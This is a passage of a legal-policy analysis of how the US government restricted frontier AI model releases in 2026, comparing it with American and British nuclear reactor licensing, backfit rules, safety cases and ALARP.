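Commerce also never explained in public why it acted only against Anthropic, although Anthropic says that rival models could do the same things. One possible reason is that a bypass matters more when the model is more capable. Another is that the government was targeting the company again, a speculation reported by Just Security. In February the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over how the armed forces could use its models. On 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, struck down that designation as a violation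 of Anthropic's constitutional rights. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as writing that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate". Her ruling concerned the Pentagon and does not establish Lutnick's motives, but it makes the suspicion harder to dismiss. Commerce could have addressed that suspicion most easily by explaining its decision in public.

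### Review and the Legion lawsuit

Anthropic made its models available again in 18 days by negotiating rather than suing. HSF Kramer concluded that cooperation may get a business faster and better results than litigation. That is sensible advice for each company, but if every company follows it, no judge will decide whether the government has the power it claims.

A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion is an American company with employees in Canada, and it had built its product on Fable 5. It asked the judge to vacate the directive and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports. It also relied on the protection that sanctions law gives to "informational materials"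 such as books and films, which it said covers a model and its answers.

Section 4821 makes the case difficult for Legion because the company cannot simply challenge the directive as arbitrary. Courts will usually still hear a claim that officials violated the Constitution. They will sometimes hear a claim that officials acted entirely outside their statute, but such claims rarely succeed. The government could also argue that *Loper Bright* helps Legion less than it helped the herring fishing companies in that case, because the decision interpreted section 706, which section 4821 excludes. A judge who agreed to hear the claim would still have to decide what the Reform Act means.

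Lutnick lifted the restrictions a week after Legion filed, so the government can also argue that the case is moot. Legion's best answer, following *West Virginia*, is that the government remains free to impose similar limits later. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved a right to change his mind. In July, Kessler told a House committee that BIS had "tools at our disposal" for restricting the spread of models, S&P Global reported. By early December 2026, nobody had reported a ruling or dismissal in the case.

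### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI received a request instead of a letter. On 26 June it announced its GPT-5.6 models but offered them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the models to everyone that day. OpenAI described the limited preview as a short-term step towards broader availability. The administration told OpenAI on 8 July that it could go ahead with a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress.

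OpenAI did not strictly need a licence, because releasing GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June would have broken no law. But it had seen Commerce shut down Anthropic's models two weeks earlier. In those circumstances a request can be nearly as effective as an order, and it is harder to challenge because there is no document for a court to set aside and no legal provision to interpret. Four of the five tests are almost impossible to apply to a request. On authority, officials can truthfully say that they do not need a statute to make one.

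The framework in the executive order was supposed to replace such improvised requests with a known procedure. On 3 August an official confirmed that the administration had finished the framework and would discuss it with industry the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

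When a coalition from the left and right called for the review framework to be published, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that large developers had received a preview, while developers of open-source models had largely been left out. A developer that hasn't seen the framework cannot plan its launch around the review. Kessler's remark about the tools at BIS's disposal was a warning to companies that do not follow the pathway in the executive order. Taken at face value, it means a company could lose access to its market for departing from a procedure it was never allowed to read. That is much closer to the problem in the General Electric case than the letter to Anthropic was.

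Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued at the start of September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, describes the suit as an attempt to enforce that request. The group also wants records identifying the framework's legal authority and the trusted partners.

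On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would withhold them all. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that the government gave the plaintiffs, which includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government claims three exemptions for this document, which protect classified information, information that another statute keeps secret, and privileged internal discussion. The third is the least convincing for a finished document, because courts do not let an agency use it to hide the rules it applies. The claim that the text is classified may be enough by itself to justify withholding it. The order makes the testing process secret, and officials have an understandable reason not to publish the level of hacking skill at which they begin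 to worry, but the reason for keeping the procedure and the deadlines secret is less clear.

In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. By early December, nobody had reported the framework's publication.

The administration added another voluntary arrangement on 29 September, when six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Its terms include internal controls, a team to check them, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that on 3 December the companies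 agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. The Accord is public, unlike the framework, but missing these dates would not break the law.

### Whether the government should have early access

Few of the critics object to early access itself. Anthropic wants governments to test models and safeguards before release, under rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. On the day its models went offline, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts", and that the directive did not meet that standard. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

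The practical case for early access is that it gives defenders time to fix some flaws before attackers find them. A model that finds unknown vulnerabilities helps both defenders and attackers, so hospitals, banks and utilities would benefit from using it a few weeks before everyone else. Officials may also know of threats that a developer cannot see, and they have less reason to hurry the launch. A thirty-day delay is small compared with the damage from a successful attack on a power grid, but it is a long time for a company whose rival may release a better model in the same month.

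The objections are mostly about secrecy and the lack of limits on officials. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or who approves a model from a company in which his family has invested while holding back a competitor's. Officials might also privately demand that a model give politically welcome answers as a condition of release. Nobody has shown that any of these abuses happened in 2026, but they are hard to rule out when the list of partners and the terms of release are both secret.

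Members of both parties raised related concerns at the July hearing S&P Global covered. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that major policy is increasingly made through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to all. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

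His reply makes sense if the only alternative to private letters is a long set of rules that will soon be out of date. But a short statute could keep the emergency letter while requiring the government to publish its reasons within a few weeks, ending the restriction after a fixed period, and allowing the developer to go to court. The Center for American Progress proposes a similar temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and a possible congressional override. Several bills in Congress would replace the improvised powers with statutory ones.

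## United States nuclear reactor licences

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has a much stronger legal basis than the Commerce Department had in June 2026, when it had to stretch an export statute to restrict an AI model. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes it unlawful to run a reactor without a licence and gives the NRC very broad power to set and change licence conditions. Most later disputes have been about how freely the NRC may use that power on plants it has already approved.

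### The power to set and change conditions

Section 161 of the Act lets the NRC set standards by rule, regulation or order, as it thinks "necessary or desirable" to protect health or to minimise danger to life or property. Because the NRC can act by order, it can impose a requirement on a single operator. Under section 187, new rules can later change the terms of every licence, so an operator cannot insist on the rules that applied when it built the plant.

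The Administrative Procedure Act gives a licence holder little protection against new conditions added during the licence term. Section 189 of the Atomic Energy Act adds some protection. Anyone whose interests a licence amendment may affect can request a hearing, and can then ask a federal appeals court to review the result.

An operator can use a hearing on an NRC order to argue that a licence condition is too strict, but a neighbour who thinks the condition too weak can only petition the NRC to do more, and courts rarely review a refusal. In the early 1980s, the NRC fined the owner of the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts and ordered it to improve its management. The state's attorney general, Francis Bellotti, sought a hearing to argue for stronger measures. In *Bellotti v. NRC* (1983), the appeals court in Washington allowed the NRC to refuse him a hearing, because the agency may limit a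 hearing to whether its order should stand.

Under section 182 of the Atomic Energy Act, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must find, before licensing a reactor, that its operation will give "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The Act doesn't define the phrase. Courts have held that it does not mean zero risk, and the NRC decides what is adequate mainly by engineering judgement. Every plant must meet this minimum regardless of cost. Section 161 lets the NRC require more than the minimum, and the NRC may consider cost only when it does so.

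### What binds an operator

An operator deals with several types of NRC document, along with promises of its own, and they differ a good deal in legal force.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Every licensee of the kind it covers | The NRC makes a new rule, normally after public comment |
| Technical specification | The operator of one plant | The operator obtains a licence amendment, or the NRC orders one |
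| Other licence condition | One operator, or all of them if a regulation puts the condition in every licence | By amendment, order or new rule |
| Order | The licensees it names | The NRC relaxes or withdraws it, sometimes after a hearing |
| Operator's written commitment | Nobody directly, unless a licence, rule or order includes it | The operator can usually revise it |
| Staff guidance | Nobody | The staff revise it |

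Technical specifications are the operating limits in a licence. They state, for example, how many emergency generators must be in working order and how long one may be out of service before the operators have to shut the reactor down. Section 50.54(x) of the NRC's regulations lets operators depart from licence conditions, including these limits, in an emergency if they must act immediately to protect the public and can see no adequate way to do so within the licence.

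Guidance describes one way of meeting a regulation, and an operator may propose another. Most operators follow the guidance because they know the regulator's staff will accept that approach.

The commitments Anthropic gave the government in June 2026 resemble an operator's written commitments. The NRC cannot normally fine an operator just for breaking a commitment, but it can order the operator to alter the plant to conform to it, without having to show that the alteration is worth the money.

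### A presumption of safety, and a few rigid limits

Opponents of the Maine Yankee plant argued in the early 1970s that it might still be too dangerous even if it met every regulation, and that the licensing board had to weigh the remaining risk. The appeal board of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, disagreed. It reasoned that the Commission had already decided what was safe enough when it wrote its regulations, so a plant that met them would ordinarily qualify for its licence. The appeals court in Washington upheld the licence in *Citizens for Safe Power v. NRC* (1975) and observed that the Act does not demand absolute assurance of safety.

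The Maine Yankee decisions established a presumption that evidence can overturn. But an opponent of one plant usually cannot attack a regulation in that plant's hearing. The opponent must first show special circumstances that make the regulation unsuitable there, or ask the NRC to change it for all plants. This saves the agency from arguing the same question at every plant. But if the regulations don't cover a hazard, the licensing hearings probably won't either.

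In a 1979 decision about storing more used fuel at the Trojan plant in Oregon, the NRC's appeal board limited what must be written into a licence. An operator's safety analysis report describes the plant in great detail, and if every detail became a licence condition, the operator would need permission to change any of them. The board held that neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the regulations require this. It reserved technical specifications for matters on which a rigid limit is necessary to keep an abnormal event from becoming an immediate threat to the public.

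In the 1990s, the NRC built on the Trojan decision by writing criteria for what belongs in the technical specifications. Operators can change many other details without the NRC's prior approval, unless the change would more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident. A licence for a frontier developer would have to make a similar distinction. Changing a limit on who can copy a model's weights might require the regulator's approval, but changing the format of an internal test report would not.

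### Why the NRC restrained itself

A backfit is a change that the NRC requires at a plant it has already approved. The Atomic Energy Commission adopted a backfit rule in 1970, but its staff seldom applied it formally. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC issued many new requirements, some for plants that were half built. Senior NRC officials visited utilities in 1981 and came back worried that the pace of the demands had itself become a safety problem, because it distracted managers from running their plants.

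Many upgrades began without any rule or order. An operator regularly needs the staff's approval, and each week of delay may cost it a lot of money. A reviewer who wants a second pump can keep asking questions until the operator offers to install one. Because the operator agreed voluntarily, nobody has to show that the pump is worth its cost, and no court will examine the decision. OpenAI was in a similar position in June 2026, when the government asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

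In 1985 the NRC adopted a stricter rule, which required its staff to justify a backfit in writing and to weigh the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the rule in court. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the appeals court in Washington held that the Act forbids the NRC to consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires, but permits it to do so when seeking safety beyond that level. The court struck down the 1985 rule because the rule was too unclear for it to be confident that the NRC would keep these two decisions apart.

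The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988 so that the cost test does not apply to measures needed for adequate protection. The group sued again, arguing that the agency still had not defined "adequate" and so could consider cost without saying so. In 1989 the same court upheld the new rule and accepted that the NRC could use its technical judgement to decide case by case what adequate protection means.

The group had a point, because an agency that never defines the minimum can always classify an expensive measure as an optional extra. But a fixed number would have been hard to defend for accidents that had never happened. The 1987 decision probably survives *Loper Bright*, since the judges interpreted the Act themselves. The 1989 decision looks fairly safe too, because Congress uses words like "adequate" to leave a choice to an agency.

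### How the backfit rule works

The current rule is section 50.109 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. *Backfitting*, the government's online text of the rule in the eCFR, sets out four questions that the staff have to work through.

1. *Is it a backfit?* The rule covers changes to a plant's equipment or design, and to the procedures or organisation needed to build or run it. The change must result from a new or amended regulation, or from a staff position on what the regulations mean that is new or differs from an earlier one. For a plant with an operating licence, the rule protects against changes after the date of that licence.
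2. *Does an exception apply?* The NRC can skip the cost analysis if the change is necessary to bring the plant into compliance with its licence, the rules, an order or the operator's written commitments. It can also skip the analysis if the change is necessary for adequate protection, or if the agency is defining or redefining what level of protection is adequate. It must document its reasons, although in an emergency it may do so afterwards.
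3. *If no exception applies, is the change worth making?* The NRC must find that the backfit would bring a "substantial increase" in overall protection. It must also find that the increase justifies the direct and indirect costs at that plant. The analysis may cover radiation doses to workers, the cost of shutting down during installation, and the possibility that new equipment makes the plant harder to run.
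4. *Who chooses the method?* Ordinarily the operator does. If the NRC has to prescribe one method of compliance or adequate protection, it may consider cost in choosing among methods that achieve the objective.

The rule is effective against informal pressure because the first question includes staff positions. An inspector who announces that an old regulation now requires a second pump is proposing a backfit, even though the wording of the regulation hasn't changed. Guidance can also be a backfit if the staff impose it on existing plants. The rule also forbids the staff to withhold any licensing action while a backfit analysis is pending, which removes the most obvious means of pressure. Under the NRC's 1990 backfitting guidelines, the staff must also justify formal requests for information, because answering them can take an operator months.

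The compliance exception is the easiest to abuse, because the staff can present a new opinion as the correct reading of an old rule. In 2015 the staff used it against Exelon, then the operator of the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois. They said the company's analysis of certain safety valves did not comply with the regulations. Exelon appealed within the agency and pointed out that the staff had accepted its approach years before. In 2016 the NRC's top career official agreed and withdrew the demand, so Exelon never had to go to court. The case resembles General Electric's dispute over its solvent, except that the backfit rule protected Exelon before it had spent money on new valves or paid a fine.

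The NRC still makes informal requests, and they can improve safety. In a 1989 letter, it encouraged the operators of one type of boiling-water reactor to voluntarily install a stronger vent, which would relieve pressure in the containment during an accident. It said its staff would begin a backfit analysis for plants that declined. Nearly all the operators installed a vent, and did so quickly, but no regulation set how reliable it had to be. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the NRC found that the designs varied widely and ordered the operators to fit reliable vents.

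### A small cost-benefit sum

To compare safety benefits with costs, the NRC puts a dollar value on radiation dose. It measures the total dose across a population in person-rem. If 1,000 people each receive one rem, the total is 1,000 person-rem. In guidance updated in 2022, the NRC valued each person-rem averted at $5,200. It got this figure by multiplying about $9 million per statistical life by a fatal cancer risk of roughly 5.8 in 10,000 per person-rem, then rounding the result.

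Suppose a new pump costs $1.5 million and the plant will run for another 20 years. The pump would lower the yearly chance of a severe release by 5 in a million, and such a release would expose the surrounding population to 4 million person-rem. These figures are invented, but the method is roughly the one the staff use.

- Dose averted per year: 0.000005 × 4,000,000 = 20 person-rem
- Value per year: 20 × $5,200 = $104,000
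- Value over 20 years, without discounting: $2.08 million

On that basis the pump is worth buying, but the NRC normally discounts future benefits, at both 3 and 7 per cent a year. At 3 per cent the benefit is worth about $1.55 million today, so the pump is just worth buying. At 7 per cent the benefit is worth $1.10 million, and the pump is not worth buying. The staff would also count damage to property outside the plant. If a release would cause $10 billion of such damage, the pump saves another $50,000 a year on average. That raises the total benefit at 7 per cent to about $1.63 million, which makes the pump worth buying at either rate.

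The pump still has to provide a substantial increase in protection. An improvement of 5 in a million may be too small to qualify, and then the NRC could not require the pump even if it were cheap. The calculation also depends on accident probabilities that nobody can observe directly. Engineers estimate them by combining the failure rates of individual parts, for which they have decades of records. Nobody has comparable records for the ways an AI model might help cause a catastrophe, so a backfit rule for AI that relied on such a calculation would either block most new safety conditions or encourage people to make up numbers.

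### From an order to a rule after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. American rules already required plants to survive a total loss of alternating current, but usually for only four or eight hours. They did not cover a disaster that disabled every reactor on a site for days. An American plant could therefore meet the regulations, and benefit from the *Maine Yankee* presumption, without being ready for what had happened in Japan.

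An NRC task force reported in July 2011 that American plants posed no imminent risk, but recommended many changes. On 12 March 2012 the NRC issued order EA-12-049, which modified the licences of all operating reactors. The order required operators to be able to cool the reactor core and used fuel, and keep the containment intact, after an extreme natural event that cut off alternating current and normal access to cooling water. They had to plan for all reactors on a site being affected at once. They would rely first on installed equipment, then on portable pumps and generators at the site, and finally on outside help for as long as necessary.

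The NRC treated these measures as necessary for adequate protection, so they did not have to pass the cost test. That seems inconsistent with its assurance that the plants were already safe to run. The best explanation is that Fukushima had changed the agency's view of what adequate protection requires, which the backfit rule expressly allows. The commissioners justified a companion order on gauges for used-fuel pools less convincingly. They exempted it from the backfit rule without claiming that the gauges were necessary for adequate protection.

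Operators had until 28 February 2013 to submit plans and until the end of 2016 at the latest to carry them out. The order stated what they had to achieve but left much of the method open. The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, wrote a detailed guide to portable equipment, and the NRC staff endorsed it in August 2012 as an acceptable way to comply. This made the guide official guidance, but an operator could still propose another method.

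The NRC sent essentially the same requirement to every operator, creating something close to a general rule without formal public comment. Justice Douglas had warned against this practice in his dissent in *Wyman-Gordon*. The urgency was a reasonable excuse in 2012, but it could not justify leaving the order in place indefinitely. The NRC proposed a rule in 2015 and published the final version, section 50.155, in August 2019. The rule replaced the two orders and incorporated requirements for coping with large fires and explosions that dated from after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

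The commissioners also narrowed the requirement when they made it a rule. After Fukushima, the NRC had told operators to reassess the earthquakes and floods that could strike their sites, and some found worse hazards than the plants' designers had assumed. The staff's draft would have required all plants to prepare their emergency measures for the reassessed hazards. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement. The majority thought the staff had not justified it under the backfit rule, and preferred to address the hazards site by site. The dissenters thought this abandoned one of the main lessons of the accident. The NRC could still impose a requirement on an individual operator whose flood risk had increased, but the staff would have to justify each one.

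### What the 2025 reform has changed

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and issue final rules within 18 months, by November 2026. The agency will miss that deadline for the main reactor rules. According to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), as of 1 September the NRC planned to publish the final versions in February and March 2027.

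The backfit rule was still in force, unamended, in July 2026, but a proposal the NRC announced in September may change it. According to Hale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, the proposal's aims include updating how the agency establishes "new or revised requirements for existing facilities", which is what the backfit rule governs. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance gives 31 March 2027 as the planned date for the final version. The mitigation rule that followed Fukushima does not appear by name among the planned changes.

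The executive order also asked for "stringent thresholds" before the NRC may demand design changes at a reactor under construction. The NRC responded in a separate July proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The agency can currently change a design it has certified for repeated use partly to make reactors more alike. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC would give up standardisation as a ground for such changes. This is a modest concession, since uniformity is a weaker reason than safety to interrupt construction.

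Other parts of the July proposal could matter more. The NRC would let a renewed operating licence run for up to 40 years instead of 20, and operators could use estimates of accident risk to show that a change to the plant does not need approval. Licences to manufacture reactors in factories could also last 40 years, up from 15. According to Power Magazine, the agency argues that safety would not suffer because it could still impose new requirements if a problem emerged. But if renewals come less often, the NRC will have to apply new knowledge to old plants mainly through backfits, so any further limit on backfits will have a larger effect.

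A third proposal affects the cost-benefit calculation. The executive order told the NRC to reconsider the linear model of radiation risk, which assumes that even a very small dose slightly raises the chance of cancer. If the agency had instead assumed that doses below some threshold were harmless, small doses spread over large populations would have been left out of the calculation, and many backfits would have become harder to justify. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the NRC kept the model because the evidence did not support a safe threshold. The agency would, however, drop the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". According to Power Magazine, officials complained that this standard had led to open-ended, subjective expectations at very low doses. The objection is partly about fair notice, since an operator can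 never be sure that it has done enough.

The NRC's completed changes are mostly procedural. A final rule of 3 November 2026 sets deadlines for contested licensing hearings and applies to proceedings announced on or after 3 December. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) calls these the most significant changes to the agency's hearing procedure since 2004, though the new hearing tracks do not cover enforcement cases. Another final rule lets applicants reuse safety data from Energy and Defense department reactor projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that critics feared this would weaken independent review, but the NRC replied that applicants must still meet all existing requirements.

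Staff losses may affect backfits sooner than any of the proposed rules. FedScoop reports that the NRC is losing staff faster than usual, and that the White House's 2027 budget would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most experienced people. Under the backfit rule, staff must write an analysis before the NRC can require an improvement beyond adequate protection. The eCFR lists several factors for that analysis, including whether the agency has the resources to carry out the backfit.

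## British nuclear site licences

British law mostly states the result a nuclear operator must achieve and leaves the operator to choose the means and defend that choice, an approach called goal-setting regulation. Operators write most of their own safety rules and commit an offence if they break them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies more on detailed published rules and on limits written into each licence. According to *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), no large nuclear state relies on one approach alone, and the NRC is moving towards goal-setting for new types of reactor.

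A goal-setting regulator can require safety before it knows which precautions will achieve it, which makes the approach attractive for AI. But licensees then have to work out what the regulator will accept, and in Britain they have often been more cautious than it required.

### Section 4 and the 36 conditions

Section 1 of the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 forbids anyone to run a reactor without a nuclear site licence. Section 4 obliges the regulator to attach the conditions it considers "necessary or desirable" in the interests of safety, the same phrase that Congress used for the NRC. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a statutory body, took over licensing in 2014. Because the Act makes ONR's opinion the test, a court would decide only whether ONR could lawfully hold that opinion, not whether the condition was needed.

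ONR can also vary or revoke a condition at any time. The Act has no equivalent of the American backfit rule, so ONR does not have to publish a cost analysis before it adds a requirement. Cost matters in Britain because of the general law on risk, which applies to every employer.

Site licences typically carry the same 36 standard conditions, according to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026). These cover subjects such as training, records, maintenance, emergencies and the licensee's organisation. Few prescribe a method. *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions*, published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) when it regulated nuclear sites, explains that most conditions require the licensee to devise and implement "adequate arrangements" in a particular area. The condition on training, for example, contains no syllabus. Inspectors judge whether the licensee's training scheme is good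 enough, and then whether its staff follow it.

A licensee that ignores its own scheme can hardly claim that it lacked fair notice of the rules. The claim is stronger if ONR prosecutes a licensee for having a scheme that was not "adequate", since the condition doesn't define the word. ONR reduces this problem by publishing its inspectors' guides and by discussing a licensee's arrangements with it long before anyone considers a prosecution.

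### From a safety case to an operating rule

Condition 14 requires arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The condition, as quoted in 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), describes it as "documentation to justify safety" at every stage from design to decommissioning. For example, a safety case for a cooling system would identify the faults that could stop the cooling, estimate how likely they are, and show that the remaining equipment could keep the plant safe if they occurred.

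ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) reproduces the conditions in full. Under condition 14, ONR can require the licensee to provide copies of a safety case and to submit parts of its arrangements for approval. The licensee still writes the case, and is supposed to write it mainly for the people who run the plant.

Condition 23 makes parts of the safety case binding. For any operation that may affect safety, the licensee must produce an adequate safety case and identify the limits on which it depends. The licensee must comply with these limits, called operating rules, at all times. If the safety case for the cooling system assumes that two pumps are always available, that assumption becomes an operating rule, and running the reactor with only one available breaches the licence. The same standard condition therefore produces different binding limits at each site.

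A frontier developer could work under a similar condition. Suppose it argued in its safety case that thieves were unlikely to steal a model because only 20 employees could copy the weights. That limit would become an operating rule, and the developer would have to revise its safety case before giving access to a twenty-first person. The regulator would have to judge whether the argument for the limit was sound, but it would not have to choose the number.

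### Consents, approvals and directions

The standard conditions also give ONR powers to intervene at a single site without amending the licence. It has three main ones:

- A *consent* allows the licensee to go past a hold point, a stage at which it must stop until ONR agrees. ONR can, for example, require its consent before a reactor restarts after a periodic shutdown.
- An *approval* fixes an arrangement or an operating rule. Once ONR has approved it, the licensee may not change it without a further approval.
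- A *direction* orders the licensee to do something. Under condition 31, ONR can direct it to shut down a plant or process.

The reactors at Hunterston B in Scotland show how closely ONR can control one plant. Their cores contained thousands of graphite bricks, which crack with age. EDF, the operator, shut down Reactor 3 for inspection in March 2018 and found cracks appearing faster than it had predicted. It later estimated about 370 cracks, while its safety case allowed for 350. Before restarting the reactor, EDF had to write a new safety case and persuade ONR to accept it. This took more than two years. In August 2019 ONR allowed the neighbouring Reactor 4 to run for about four months. Neither the limit of 350 cracks nor the four-month period was in a published rule.

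An AI regulator with the same powers could let most training runs proceed and place hold points only on those that concerned it. Parliament would have to decide in advance who, besides the regulator and the developer, could take part in decisions about those holds. The 1965 Act gives neighbours no hearing comparable to the one Americans can request under section 189 of the Atomic Energy Act, so ONR and the licensee can agree on the terms of a restart without involving anyone else.

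### As low as reasonably practicable

Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, employers must protect people from risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually express this as a duty to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The leading explanation of the phrase comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), in which a miner had died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Coal Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every roadway in every mine. The Court of Appeal found for the miner's widow because the Board had to justify leaving this particular roadway unsupported and had not done so.

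Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it, and must do so before any accident happens. The owner may omit the precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. In a prosecution under the 1974 Act, the employer has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

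Fingleton reports that in nuclear practice, the size of a "gross" disproportion between a safety measure's cost and its benefit depends on the level of risk. ONR generally treats risks above its Basic Safety Level as unacceptable, and its inspectors do not normally press for more safety measures once risks are below its Basic Safety Objective. At the Basic Safety Level, a licensee may reject a measure only if it costs at least about ten times its benefit. At the Basic Safety Objective, the factor is about one. If a filter would prevent harm worth £1 million, a licensee must therefore fit it at any price up to about £10 million when the risk is at the Basic Safety Level, but can refuse to pay more than about £1 million when the risk is at the Basic Safety Objective.

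The benchmarks for radiation are based on the risk of death. HSE treats a yearly risk of one in a million as broadly acceptable for a member of the public. On the linear model of radiation risk, a dose of one sievert adds 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer. Dividing one in a million by 5 per cent per sievert gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts, a year. The legal limit for the public is 1 millisievert a year, and a transatlantic flight gives about 0.08 millisieverts.

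Courts have been inconsistent about whether the disproportion must be "gross". In early decisions, judges asked only whether the cost was disproportionate to the risk. In *Baker v. Quantum Clothing* (2011), Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording", and lawyers disagree about whether his remark binds other courts. A licensee must therefore decide whether to refuse an expensive measure without knowing which test a judge would apply.

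### Relevant good practice

ONR's inspectors usually begin with relevant good practice rather than a calculation. Relevant good practice means established standards and methods that control a particular risk well enough to satisfy the law. For example, if competent operators already fit a certain alarm, an inspector will expect to find it, and the licensee will struggle to argue that it is impracticable.

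The general duty gives unwritten safety practice legal force. ONR can prosecute a licensee for failing to reduce a risk so far as is reasonably practicable, and can use other operators' practice as evidence. "Reasonably practicable" is therefore a dynamic reference, meaning that the standard rises as practice improves. German law goes further by making current science and technology part of the licensing test.

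Documents that describe good practice vary in legal weight. In a prosecution under the 1974 Act, if the defendant did not follow a relevant part of an approved code of practice, the court will treat the breach as proved unless the defendant shows that it complied with the law in some other way. ONR's Safety Assessment Principles and technical guides are guidance for inspectors. A practice that appears only in a rival's safety case or an engineering paper is judged on its merits.

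The licensee proposes what counts as good practice, ONR decides whether it agrees, and a court makes the final decision if there is a prosecution. In practice, ONR's view usually prevails because a licensee that needs a consent soon can't wait for a court. Under ONR's licensing guide, good practice includes other guidance that "ONR considers to be" relevant. According to *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026), a new ONR policy also emphasises that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe.

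A licensee can justify departing from a practice by showing that the practice was designed for a different kind of plant, that its own method controls the risk at least as well, or that the practice would improve safety but at a grossly disproportionate cost. All of these arguments require evidence, which favours licensees with enough engineers to produce it.

Following official advice can protect a company, even if the advice later looks too lax. In *Baker*, noise in knitting factories damaged workers' hearing at levels that were acceptable under a 1972 official code. The Supreme Court held by three to two that ordinary employers could rely on the code for many years. A company that knew more than its competitors might not have the same protection, and frontier developers usually know more about their models than any regulator does.

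### Limits that the courts impose

The leading test for the validity of conditions comes from planning law. In 1962 a company received permission to store synthetic rubber in two wartime aircraft hangars, on condition that it removed the hangars by the end of 1972. The company kept them, and in *Newbury District Council v. Secretary of State for the Environment* (1980), the House of Lords, then the highest court, held the condition invalid. Under the test, a planning condition must serve a planning purpose, must fairly and reasonably relate to the permitted development, and must not be so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have imposed it. The council had a planning reason to want the hangars removed, but their removal was too loosely related to the permission to store rubber in them.

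Nuclear licensing is a different regime, so a court would apply *Newbury* by analogy. The House of Lords had already limited licence conditions in a similar way in *Mixnam's Properties v. Chertsey Urban District Council* (1964). The council could attach to caravan site licences the conditions it thought "necessary or desirable", and used this power to control rents and protect tenants from eviction. The Lords struck those conditions down because the council could regulate the owner's use of the site but not the terms of the owner's contracts with tenants. ONR's similarly worded power to attach conditions "in the interests of safety" would not support a condition about a power station's electricity prices.

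A regulator cannot demand a payment just because the money would do good. In *R (Wright) v. Resilient Energy Severndale* (2019), a company seeking permission for a wind turbine had promised part of its turnover to a local community fund, and the council made this a condition of the permission. The Supreme Court upheld the decision to quash the permission because the donation did not relate to the use of the land. A British AI regulator that required free computing power, like the allocation Anthropic offered in June 2026, would have a stronger legal case if it needed the power to test the licensed model than if it wanted the power for general research.

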